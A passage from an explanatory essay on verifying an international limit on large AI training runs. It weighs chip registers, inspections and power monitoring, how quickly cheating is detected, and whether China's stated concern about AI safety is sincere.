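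**Monitoring power use.** Satellites can photograph new substations and cooling plants and measure their heat, and electricity companies know who their large customers are. A new 45-megawatt load with no declared factory to explain it ought to attract attention. But a state could put the chips next to an aluminium smelter, which uses many times more power, or divide them among ten 4.5-megawatt sites that resemble ordinary business data centres. Dividing the chips slows training, though researchers keep finding ways to train with less traffic between sites. At the stricter limit of 10²⁴, the hidden site would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, so power monitoring would be useless.

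| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips moved from declared sites | Smuggled, older or home-made chips that nobody declared |
| Data centre inspection | Forbidden training at a declared site | Undeclared sites, and some training disguised as ordinary use |
| Power monitoring | One large hidden site | Small or scattered sites, and sites beside heavy industry |

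The three checks don't fail independently. A government that had planned for them would escape all three by putting smuggled chips in ten small buildings. The share of violations that all three miss would therefore be higher than the roughly 6% expected if each missed 40% independently.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) propose combining six checks that fail for different reasons. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. A hidden site of 32,000 chips needs hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. They think the six checks together could eventually let states verify each other's large-scale AI work with some confidence, but when they wrote, many of the devices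 did not yet exist and nobody had tested them against a determined cheat.

A fixed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed exactly at the limit could, after four years, build a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. The parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly and renegotiate it each time.

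How quickly inspectors notice cheating matters more than whether they eventually notice it. With the larger temptation of 9 in the repeated game, the minimum weight on next year was 0.75 when a partner noticed cheating after a year. If inspectors find the hidden site within three months, before the run has finished, the minimum falls to 0.32. If detection takes three years, it rises to 0.91. By then, any punishment may come too late to matter if the forbidden model has given its owner a lasting lead. AI inspectors would therefore have to find violations sooner than chemical weapons inspectors had to find old stockpiles.

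### Whether China's concern is real

A limit would be easier to rely on if China wanted one for its own reasons, and several people who follow Chinese policy think it might. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks. China's national emergency plan, revised that year, covers AI alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. In September 2025 a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published a second version of its AI safety framework, which discusses people losing control of AI systems and terrorists using them to build weapons. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of the year than in the previous three years.

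Xi also urged AI safeguards at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He raised the subject again in Shenzhen.

Speeches like these require no sacrifice, and Xi might make them whatever he believed. China is behind in advanced chips, so a limit on the largest training runs would hold back American companies first. China also benefits from looking like the responsible power while Washington refuses to regulate. Trump's claim that China too wanted to leave AI where it is suggests that Xi may have been less demanding in private than in public, though Trump had his own reasons for saying so.

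China's binding rules are better evidence than its speeches, because they burden Chinese companies. Developers must submit chatbots to the authorities for assessment before offering them to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and most of the assessment concerns politics. A company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values" and refuses questions that the Party dislikes. The rules are therefore strong evidence that the government wants to control what models say, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous one. The government's support for open-source models, which Colville stresses, is another reason to doubt that it would.

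A neglected reply to this is that a ruling party afraid of losing control of a newspaper has good reason to fear losing control of an AI system cleverer than its censors. On that reasoning, the motive behind the repression is also a motive for restraint, at least on loss of control, and China's human rights record would be a poor argument for doubting it. The same motive makes a promise to limit surveillance almost worthless. Whether a pledge concerns loss of control or surveillance therefore matters more than how sincere Xi sounded in announcing it.

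A useful test would be to ask a government for something it would rather not give if it were only pretending to care. China could publish the results of dangerous-capability tests on its leading models, name the office that answers the incident channel, or let foreign experts watch a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Such exchanges would be easier to agree on, but they would show less about either side because nothing sensitive would be shared.

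### Believing a repressive signatory and a democratic one

If repression shows that a state is generally unreliable, Washington should initially doubt Beijing's reports and London should initially trust Washington's. The count of who kept the Seoul commitments gives this view some support, but it covered only the publication of documents, which companies rather than governments had promised. No comparable count yet exists for incident reports or training limits.

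If compliance depends on the agreement, a partner should first ask which state would be tempted to break it. The United States and China would both gain by hiding an accident that exposed a weakness, so a partner should discount American silence about laboratories nearly as much as Chinese silence. The United States, though a democracy, may be even more tempted than China to break a training limit, because American companies have the most chips and the most advanced models and would have to give up more of what they could otherwise build. Bessent says that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason for the United States to sign a limit only if China is sure to be stopped. China's incentive to cheat would grow as it caught up, so a partner would have to keep reassessing both countries.

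Courts, legislatures and a free press make the clearest difference to what outsiders can find out. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's Australian incident became public because the company disclosed it, though journalists and lawmakers might have found it anyway. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The Chinese government would therefore probably learn of a serious accident almost as soon as the US government would learn of an American one, but a Chinese engineer who told a foreign journalist about it could go to prison.

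Three of the six verification checks that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people being willing to talk, and would work much better in California than in Guizhou. A treaty that applied the same checks to the United States and China would therefore leave China less closely watched. To make up for it, the parties would need either more hardware monitoring and more intrusive inspections in China, which Beijing would no doubt call discrimination, or enough monitoring everywhere that nobody had to rely on whistleblowers.

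Openness is less reassuring to a partner who fears that the United States will change its mind. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs. Anyone who had relied on it knew the same day, but if Beijing quietly stopped enforcing a similar rule on its own companies, Washington might not find out for years.
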